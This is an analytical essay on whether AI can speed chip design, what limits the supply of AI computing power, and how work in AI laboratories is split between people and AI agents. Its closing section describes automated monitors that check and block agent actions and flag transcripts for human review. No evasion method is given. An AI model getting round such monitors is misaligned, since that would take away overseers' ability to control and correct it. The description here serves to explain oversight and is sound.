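A better chip design gets more computing out of the same wafer, without new fabs or extra EUV machines. The Samsung engineer's estimate covers only how many chips the industry can make, so it leaves out this effect, called the chip-technology loop.

Designing a chip is mostly office work. Engineers decide what the chip should contain, describe its logic in code, check that the code works as intended, and arrange billions of transistors and the wires between them. Checking takes much of the time, because a mistake that reaches the fab can mean new masks and months of waiting for new wafers. A computer can simulate digital logic almost exactly, though slowly, so AI can test many design ideas without making a chip. Engineers trying to raise a fab's yield have no simulation this accurate.

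AI has already contributed to real chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers did in months. Google used it for its own AI chips. Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did better. Google replied that Kahng's team hadn't trained the system in advance, as its own team had. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already refined, and Google included the change in a forthcoming AI chip. Both results concern particular steps in chip design, and neither shows how much faster AI could design a whole chip.

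According to Wei's remarks in Tom's Hardware, customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process and to work with TSMC on fitting the two together. Qualifying the chip and ramping up production take another one to two years. Wei was explaining why rivals can't reach the leading edge through spending alone, but the same delay applies to an AI's ideas. If AI cut the design stage to six months, the total would fall from 3–5 years to 1.5–2.5 years. It could fall further for a new design on a process that TSMC already runs at high volume.

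The new chips would then raise a laboratory's computing power only gradually, because it would still be using its old ones. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and adds 50 a year. If the new ones are twice as fast, after a year it has the computing power of 200 old chips instead of 150, a gain of a third. After two years the gain is a half. The gains would be smaller if memory didn't keep up, because the faster processors would have to wait for data.

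### Feedback through hardware research

Better chips would also speed up the research that produces the next improvements. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this process, assuming that progress in each field of research makes research in the others more productive, but that new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Automation can make up for this through technological feedback, when better AI and better chips speed up research in several fields, and economic feedback, when higher output pays for more research. If together these outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth keeps accelerating, which the paper calls explosive.

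A simplified version with only software and hardware research shows why the links between fields matter. Let $s$ be the percentage by which 1 per cent better software raises the rate of software improvement, and $h$ the same for hardware. If both are below 1, progress in each field would slow down on its own. Let $x$ be the effect of 1 per cent better hardware on software research, and $y$ the effect of 1 per cent better software on hardware research. Progress in the two fields together keeps accelerating if

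$$xy > (1-s)(1-h)$$

With invented values of 0.8 for $s$ and 0.3 for $h$, the right-hand side is 0.14. If $x$ and $y$ are both 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.16 and progress accelerates, although it would not in either field alone. If AI is less useful in hardware research and $y$ is only 0.3, the left-hand side falls to 0.12 and the acceleration fades. When software is already close to the threshold, a small change in how much hardware research AI can do may therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

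Davidson and colleagues simulated growth using a model calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of research automated in other fields, growth in the simulation reaches a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

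If it still takes three to five years to get from the start of a design to mass production, AI could take only one or perhaps two generations of chips through that process in six years. Companies release new chips more often than that because several teams work on overlapping generations, and AI could improve designs that are already under way. But an idea for a new manufacturing process or a new kind of lithography machine might not reach the laboratories within the six years.

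Davidson and colleagues also find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is plausible when the bottleneck is a human task, such as checking a design. It is less convincing when the bottleneck is a wafer that needs three months in the fab, because automating the work around it doesn't speed it up much.

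## What limits the supply of AI computing power today?

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The leading-edge fabs that make AI chips are expanding by only about 14 per cent a year.

Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The 3.3-fold figure covers every AI chip sold so far, and it includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Quarterly sales of computing power are a fairer match for the wafers that fabs process each month. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that these sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, which is still far faster than 14 per cent.

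### Where the growth comes from

Sales of computing power can grow because fabs process more wafers, because AI chips take a larger share of those wafers, or because each wafer yields more computation. The three multiply:

$$2.5 = 1.14 \times \text{growth in AI's share} \times \text{growth in computation per wafer}$$

The last term, the gain in computing power per wafer, is hard to estimate. Chips in leading AI supercomputers have become about 1.6 times as powerful each year, but partly because each chip contains more silicon. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, but it has two large processor dies instead of one, so the gain per wafer is smaller than the gain per chip. If the gain per wafer is 1.3-fold a year, which is a guess, AI's share of advanced wafers must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, and the number of wafers AI uses must be nearly doubling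 annually.

Memory and packaging had to grow at a similar pace, because a processor die can't be used until a packaging plant joins it to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS, which places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion over the same period. Both nearly doubled, although higher prices may explain some of the growth in the HBM market.

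The supply of computing power from Google's TPU chips has grown through both larger shipments and better chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20 per cent more powerful.

### AI's share of advanced wafers

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12 per cent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11 per cent for both 2024 and 2025. The share probably rose between those years, because the four designers' spending on components other than HBM roughly doubled,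 growing much faster than fabs expanded. If the share did stay flat, better chips must have contributed more than the breakdown assumes.

AI demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips has risen sharply in 2026 because all the main AI chip families are moving to that process. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the AI chips themselves.

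TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced wafers, so its sales give a rough idea of how much advanced chip production goes to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 33 per cent of its wafer revenue from the 3-nanometre process, 28 per cent from 5-nanometre, 10 per cent from 7-nanometre and 8 per cent from 2-nanometre, or 79 per cent in total, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). If AI accounts for 60 per cent of the 3-nanometre revenue, which is a guess, it accounts for about a quarter of that total. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still use a version of the 5-nanometre process, and if AI also accounts for a third of that revenue, which is another guess, its share rises to 37 per cent. Its share of wafers would be lower, because 3-nanometre wafers cost more than older ones. About 30 per cent is a reasonable working figure for 2026.

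Wafer counts also point to rapid growth in AI's use of chip supply. AI's 12 per cent share in 2025 was about 400,000 wafers. For 2026, Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers. Phones can use at most the 40 per cent of 3-nanometre output that AI leaves, so AI must be getting at least 650,000 of these wafers, not counting any used for Blackwell chips.

### When the share stops rising

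AI's share of advanced wafers can't keep growing 1.7-fold a year for long. The table starts from 30 per cent in 2026 and assumes that the share never exceeds 80 per cent, because phones, laptops and other servers also need them. It also assumes that wafer capacity keeps growing by 14 per cent a year and computation per wafer by 30 per cent.

| Year | AI's share of advanced wafers | Growth in computing power sold that year | Growth in the total stock |
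|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 51% | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2028 | 80% | 2.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2029 | 80% | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2030 | 80% | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

Once AI chips' share of wafer capacity stops rising, sales of computing power double every 21 months instead of every nine. Growth in the total stock slows more gradually, because earlier sales were small compared with each new year's. If wafer capacity grew by 25 per cent a year instead of 14, sales would still grow only 1.6-fold a year.

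Faster expansion of the most advanced chipmaking capacity may delay the slowdown a little. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). AI chips will move to that process next. In October the company left its 2026 capital spending plan unchanged at $60 billion to $64 billion, but it expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

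Growth in computing capacity also understates growth in the amount of AI work that chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity matters more to a laboratory that wants more AI researchers.

### How to tell which shortage binds

The wafer calculation covers the next several years. It doesn't show what limits supply now, because a shortage of memory or electricity could leave some of the wafers unused.

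Suppose a company has 100,000 finished chips but enough powered space for only 80,000. The other 20,000 sit in a warehouse, and the company would pay heavily for more powered space and wait for it if necessary. So when a shortage of one input limits supply, that input should have rising prices and long queues, and equipment that depends on it should sit idle.

Idle equipment is the best evidence of what limits supply, because it shows which input is missing and that the equipment itself is not. Prices can mislead when buyers and sellers agreed on them years earlier. Queues can mislead because joining one often costs little, and a worried buyer may join several.

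Chiam and colleagues report that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips were still rising in March 2026, although the chips were almost two generations old. They asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had taken everything. This shows that the limit was the supply of finished computing power rather than demand for it, but not which input was missing.

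### Memory or wafers?

Most experts agree that memory and advanced wafers are both in short supply, but disagree about which is scarcer. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and rank memory next. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that memory had become the bottleneck in 2025 and would probably remain so through 2027, with wafers becoming a more serious problem over the next few years.

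There is plenty of evidence for a memory shortage. SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM, said in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Contracts of up to five years with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

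Customers are acting as though memory is scarce. They have paid deposits, and some have reportedly offered to finance new production lines and the EUV machines for them. These actions are stronger evidence of a shortage than a memory company's own statements, because the company has a reason to exaggerate: worried customers sign longer contracts.

Higher spending has added little memory wafer capacity so far. SEMI's *AI-driven Demand for HBM, DDR5 and Data Storage Lifts Memory Investment Outlook* (2026) forecasts that spending on equipment for memory fabs will rise by 29 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2027, but that capacity for memory of all kinds will grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Much of the spending goes towards upgrading existing lines to make more advanced memory, which takes more processing per wafer.

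Memory makers can shift production from phones and laptops to AI, but they gain much less HBM than the ordinary memory they give up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 per cent fall in consumer shipments would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 per cent of 2026's HBM demand. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would make only about 27 per cent more HBM. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because rising prices have made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM.

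TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are just as busy. Chiam and colleagues expected them to run above their official capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some steps to other fabs to produce more wafers. But TSMC could give AI customers a larger share. Moving a quarter of the wafers used for phone chips to AI would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if enough memory were available for them.

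The best evidence on whether memory or processor wafers are scarcer comes from a change in chip design. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that some customers are moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. SK Hynix says they are doing this to build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory, and that customers want more than twice as much as it can deliver. Using eight memory dies per stack instead of 12 allows up to 50 per cent more AI chips from the same number of dies, though each chip has less memory unless the dies hold more. A designer short of processor dies would have little reason to make this change, so memory was probably scarcer than processor wafers in autumn 2026, at least for these customers.

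Profits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, compared with 58.7 per cent at TSMC. But much of SK Hynix's increase came from ordinary memory, and TSMC may be charging less than it could in order to keep its customers.

Processor dies could replace memory as the tighter limit in 2027. If AI takes 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, there will be little phone-chip production left to switch to AI, and TSMC won't be able to make enough processor dies to use any extra memory.

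### Packaging

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and it grew almost fivefold in two years. Packaging capacity can grow faster than leading-edge fab capacity because packaging doesn't require EUV machines or the roughly 1,000 steps needed to make a processor.

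Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share of CoWoS packaging at over 90 per cent for 2025 as a whole and about 80–85 per cent after the shortage eased. CoWoS exists mainly for AI chips, so they would take up most of it even if a third of the machines stood idle. The high share therefore shows only that AI chip designers can't get much more CoWoS by outbidding customers outside AI, although Epoch AI earlier took it as a sign that packaging limited production.

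By March 2026, packaging was tight but easing, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC could share the work with other companies and had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. In October, TSMC still described demand as strong and promised enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). AI chips need packaging, but more packaging capacity would probably add few of them at present.

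### Electricity

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was power, and that it might have chips in inventory it couldn't plug in. This kind of evidence matters most because it describes chips sitting idle for lack of powered buildings. It conflicts with a claim Chiam and colleagues made a few months later, that cloud companies would spend more if they could get the chips.

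The main shortage may be power in some places and chips in others. Power is local, so one company can be short of it in Virginia while another has a data hall in Texas with power but no chips. Which one is scarce can also change within months, when a large site opens or a new generation of chips arrives late.

Developers have so far found power for very large sites. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SK Hynix expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while their capital spending grows by over 60 per cent. If so, secured power would grow faster than the money to buy chips. But that power may arrive years after the contract is signed, and SK Hynix has an interest in predicting growth because it sells memory to these companies.

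Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one megawatt for a year costs about $440,000, while capital costs at Oracle's Abilene site are about $7.6 million per megawatt per year. Paying four times the usual price for electricity would therefore raise the total cost by only about a sixth. Leaving the site's finished hardware without power for a month would waste around $520 million of capital, so AI companies can afford expensive on-site generators while they wait for the grid.

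Buyers of those generators also face a queue. In December 2025 GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots. It planned to raise output to about 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, and even at that rate the queue would take more than three years to fill. Turbine makers are wary of expanding faster because a boom around 2000 left them with factories they didn't need.

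By the end of 2025, developers had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users, over twice the state's record peak demand. They won't build most of these projects, because many developers apply in several places and keep the site that gets power first. The speculative requests still cause delays because engineers have to study each one. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals, which delays serious projects too.

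### Electricians and other trades

Abilene's construction workforce of more than 8,000 comes to roughly ten workers per megawatt of computing. If the United States added 10 gigawatts a year at that rate, it would need about 100,000 construction workers at a time. If 40 per cent of them were electricians, that would be 40,000, or about 5 per cent of the roughly 820,000 electricians in the country in 2024.

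At that scale, data centres can outbid other employers. If an electrician costs $100,000 a year, doubling the pay of all 40,000 electricians would add $4 billion a year, about 1 per cent of the cost of 10 gigawatts of data centres at Abilene's price. Workers would leave office and housing projects for data centres, just as some wafers that would have gone to phone makers went to AI instead.

This would stop working if construction doubled every year. By the same arithmetic, data centres would need 320,000 electricians after three years, nearly 40 per cent of the total. An apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, so higher wages can't produce many fully trained electricians in that time. Developers can reduce the number they need by assembling electrical rooms in factories, where each worker gets more done, and trucking them to the site.

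There is less direct evidence that electricians limit supply today. The Uptime surveys found that more operators were short of electrical skills, but those operators run existing data centres. Better evidence would be finished chips sitting unused because buildings with grid power lack wiring. Nadella's complaint about a lack of ready buildings is consistent with this, but delays in permits or transformers would also explain it.

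### Permits and local opposition

A data-centre project can fail even when it has money, chips and a power company willing to supply it. The Economist reported in June 2026 that developers had cancelled at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first quarter. Residents often object to the noise, water use and possibility of higher electricity bills.

The number of cancellations is a poor measure of lost computing power, because a developer may have several possible sites for the same chips. If it builds at a second site six months later than planned, the world loses six months of that site's output. The loss would be larger if opposition spread to most of the places with spare power. Computing is concentrated enough for this to matter, since Epoch AI's explorer covers about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing in 86 sites.

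If permits were the main limit, sites that already had permission and power would become very expensive, and chips would pile up in warehouses. The shortage of older chips for rent in early 2026 counts against this, since companies that couldn't place new chips could easily have sold or rented them to somebody with space. But opposition to data centres can grow quickly, and money has less effect on it than on most shortages. A county that has banned data centres may not lift the ban in return for higher tax payments.

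### Capital

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. In March, according to Chiam and colleagues, large cloud companies would have spent more if fabs could have supplied the chips.

Money could soon become a limit. If the four companies' spending rose by 60 per cent a year, the rate SK Hynix expects for cloud companies in 2027, it would reach almost $3 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of current annual US economic output. Epoch AI has projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow after that, but lenders will want to see revenue.

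Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year while spending is growing 1.6-fold, so each dollar would have to buy about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. With the same improvement per dollar, sales of computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year if spending rose by only 20 per cent, and about 1.6-fold if spending stopped growing.

A shortage of memory can also look like a shortage of capital, because it raises prices. The investment bank Macquarie estimates that memory accounts for about a third of spending on AI data centres and expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). If the price of all memory doubled and nothing else changed, the same budget would buy 25 per cent less computing. In that case, building more memory fabs would help more than giving buyers more money.

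Investors may also pull back for reasons unrelated to chips. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), analyst Zavier Wong warns that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if funding costs or slower development of new models at laboratories slowed spending.

### Which shortages are shortages of people?

Memory and advanced wafers, the two tightest inputs in 2026, are both limited by a shortage of cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues say that neither TSMC nor the memory makers can install more equipment until they build more cleanrooms. The shortage is due more to TSMC's caution about demand than to a lack of construction workers. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Hiring more electricians in 2026 can't make up for the fabs TSMC chose not to build in 2023.

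Memory makers are still cautious about expanding. SK Hynix is building the shells of new fabs early, but it plans to open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company is protecting itself against a glut, which has ruined memory makers' profits many times. Customers are reducing that risk by paying deposits and signing long contracts.

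A shortage of skilled workers could limit how fast fabs are built as more companies build at once. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. All of them will need cleanroom pipefitters and people to install tools. There is little sign of delay so far. TSMC now expects its second Arizona fab to start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, although a shortage of skilled workers delayed the first.

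Permits and capital depend on people's decisions, and hiring more workers would do little about either. A grid operator with too few engineers to study connection requests is an exception, and AI could probably do much of that analysis.

Electrical construction is the bottleneck most plausibly caused by a shortage of workers. More electricians would finish data centres sooner where chips are waiting to be installed, and would also help build fabs, power stations and grid connections. AI can plan and check their work, but for now people have to pull the cables. Apprentices who start at the end of 2026 will finish in 2030 or 2031.

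## What do people still do in AI research at the leading laboratories?

The division of work inside an AI laboratory can change within months. Until early 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the new code at Anthropic, but by May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. People there still choose most of the goals, decide which results to believe and read at least some of what Claude writes.

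Most of the evidence on how people and AI divide the work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can't see their code or internal messages, so nobody else could have produced most of these figures. But both companies sell coding agents, and both use AI to judge how well those agents did.

### Writing code

Anthropic counts the lines engineers merge into its production code and works out which ones Claude wrote. The method misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from ordinary software rather than people, so Claude's true share is probably higher than measured. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

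Claude could write 80 per cent of the code without people writing less than they used to, because total output has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the remainder would be 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. If it wrote 90 per cent, the remainder would be 0.8 times. People at Anthropic probably do write much less code than before, and one employee had written none for about five months. But much of Claude's output is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

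The share of lines an AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the thinking. Suppose Claude writes 1,000 lines of code for an experiment, and a researcher rewrites the 20 that define how the experiment measures success. Claude has written 98 per cent of the code, but a mistake in the researcher's 20 lines could make the result worthless.

Anthropic used a classifier to sort the decisions made in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. These averages aren't specific to AI researchers, who may delegate more.

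AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) predicted this division. They said engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected automation to start with coding.

### Running jobs and fixing them

Agents have also taken over much of the work of looking after experiments. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help grew noticeably between January and August 2026. Fewer researchers now attend the office hours that several teams set up to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in a main internal help channel.

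A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. Nobody had told Claude where to look, but it could easily check its work by seeing whether a job crashed.

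Anthropic's staff succeeded in 76 per cent of their Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction.

OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person helped. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and many of these would probably count as failures under Anthropic's stricter definition. OpenAI also leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes, which may be the ones that need the most judgement.

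In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human intervention, so it is compatible with the figure for shorter tasks. A system that needs help with most half-day tasks can still save a lot of time, but someone has to notice when it needs help.

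OpenAI's agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they worked fewer hours in total than people did. These figures measure running time rather than useful work, so an hour spent on a dead end counts in full.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic also published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

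In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was either at this level, AL4, or at AL3, where a person closely directs the AI, so AL3 still made up nearly two-thirds of the total. None of the work reached AL5, where Claude would have to spot a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

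Suppose a researcher asks Claude in the evening to find out why a new model does badly on long documents, and reads its report the next morning. Claude might well have led that work, but "led" is slightly misleading, because the researcher chose the question and still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is too large for small rating errors to explain. The exact level is less certain, because Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, but a researcher's best idea may come up in an unrecorded conversation, so the index could overstate Claude's share.

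METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that it is hard to survey people reliably about such matters. The warning applies to another Anthropic figure, its research staff's estimate that AI multiplied their output about fourfold, which Anthropic itself considers somewhat too high. METR also objects that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The absence of any work at AL5 is therefore no evidence that the pace of research is unchanged.

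### Designing experiments

Claude does best when somebody has already defined success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The possible gain depends on how slow the original code is, so Anthropic doesn't claim that it can train its real models 52 times faster.

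Anthropic has also let Claude design the experiments. In April 2026 it published a project in which a group of agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for this test was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method closed:

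$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings with each other, closed 97 per cent. If the gap were between 60 and 80 per cent correct answers, for example, the people would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

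The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working a normal week put in about 80. But the agents' compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a laboratory could afford to run many such projects at once.

More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could use the score to check whether each idea had worked, but many research questions have no such score. For example, someone who suspects that a model has become worse at conversation first has to decide what "worse" means.

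### Choosing questions and judging results

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic thinks people are better at this than AI, at least for now.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort its agents' output, and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured the amount of text. A decision to abandon a project might take one sentence, and the code for the next project might take thousands of lines.

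Anthropic tried to measure research taste more directly. It went through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and prompted them to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

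Beating people is easier at moments when they are known to have gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

One can combine the two results to get a rough idea of how Claude would do overall. If a share $p$ of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves, Claude has the better idea in a share

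$$0.64p + 0.20(1 - p)$$

of cases. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only when $p$ is about 0.68, so researchers would have to be off course about two-thirds of the time before Claude's choice was usually the better one. Most real decisions probably lie somewhere between the detours and the strong moves, so the calculation is crude. But it shows why the 64 per cent figure doesn't mean that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers.

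The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. Claude could also be useful as a second opinion long before it could take over, since people who have just taken a wrong direction usually don't realise it.

Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than people suppose. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of that work. This is a fair point about where progress comes from, but somebody still has to decide which problem to fix first. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing between them matters more.

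The best outside test of AI doing research comes from Epoch AI, which tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. AI had failed every task in a smaller attempt in February.

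If an article gets most things right but draws the wrong conclusion from its data, an editor may have to redo the analysis, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI could replace 65 per cent of Epoch's staff. In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Epoch studies AI rather than building it, and some of its tasks have little to do with research, so a model could fall short because it draws bad charts. The test is still useful because Epoch doesn't sell the models and many of its tasks have no automatic score.

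### Reviewing changes

Before a change goes into a laboratory's shared code, somebody normally checks it for bugs. Anthropic says this review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need the whole working day to review eight times as much. The engineer could instead read less carefully or let AI do some of the reading.

Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes before they are merged. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its existing checks had missed all of them.

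The test doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, though. If people catch 90 of 100 bugs and Claude catches three of the ten they miss, only seven get through. But if Claude reviewed the code alone, the outcome would also depend on how many of the 90 that people catch it would find, which the test didn't measure.

Agents run commands and change files as they work, and these actions need checking as well as the code they write. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. That month it checked more than a billion actions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

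A separate system checks agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. If each took an hour to review, the work would occupy little more than one full-time employee, so this kind of human review could hardly slow research down. Its value depends on whether the software picks the right transcripts.

### Dividing up the compute

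People at OpenAI judge which ideas to pursue, and so decide broadly how to divide its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If better decisions about chips saved even 1 per cent of that, they would be worth nearly $100 million a quarter.

Agents already make small decisions about the use of compute. At OpenAI, an agent that a researcher has started can start other agents, each of which uses compute. Letting an agent divide a fixed compute budget between ten experiments may be only a small change from this. Deciding how big the budget should be is harder, because the researcher who wants the chips has to persuade other people who want them too.

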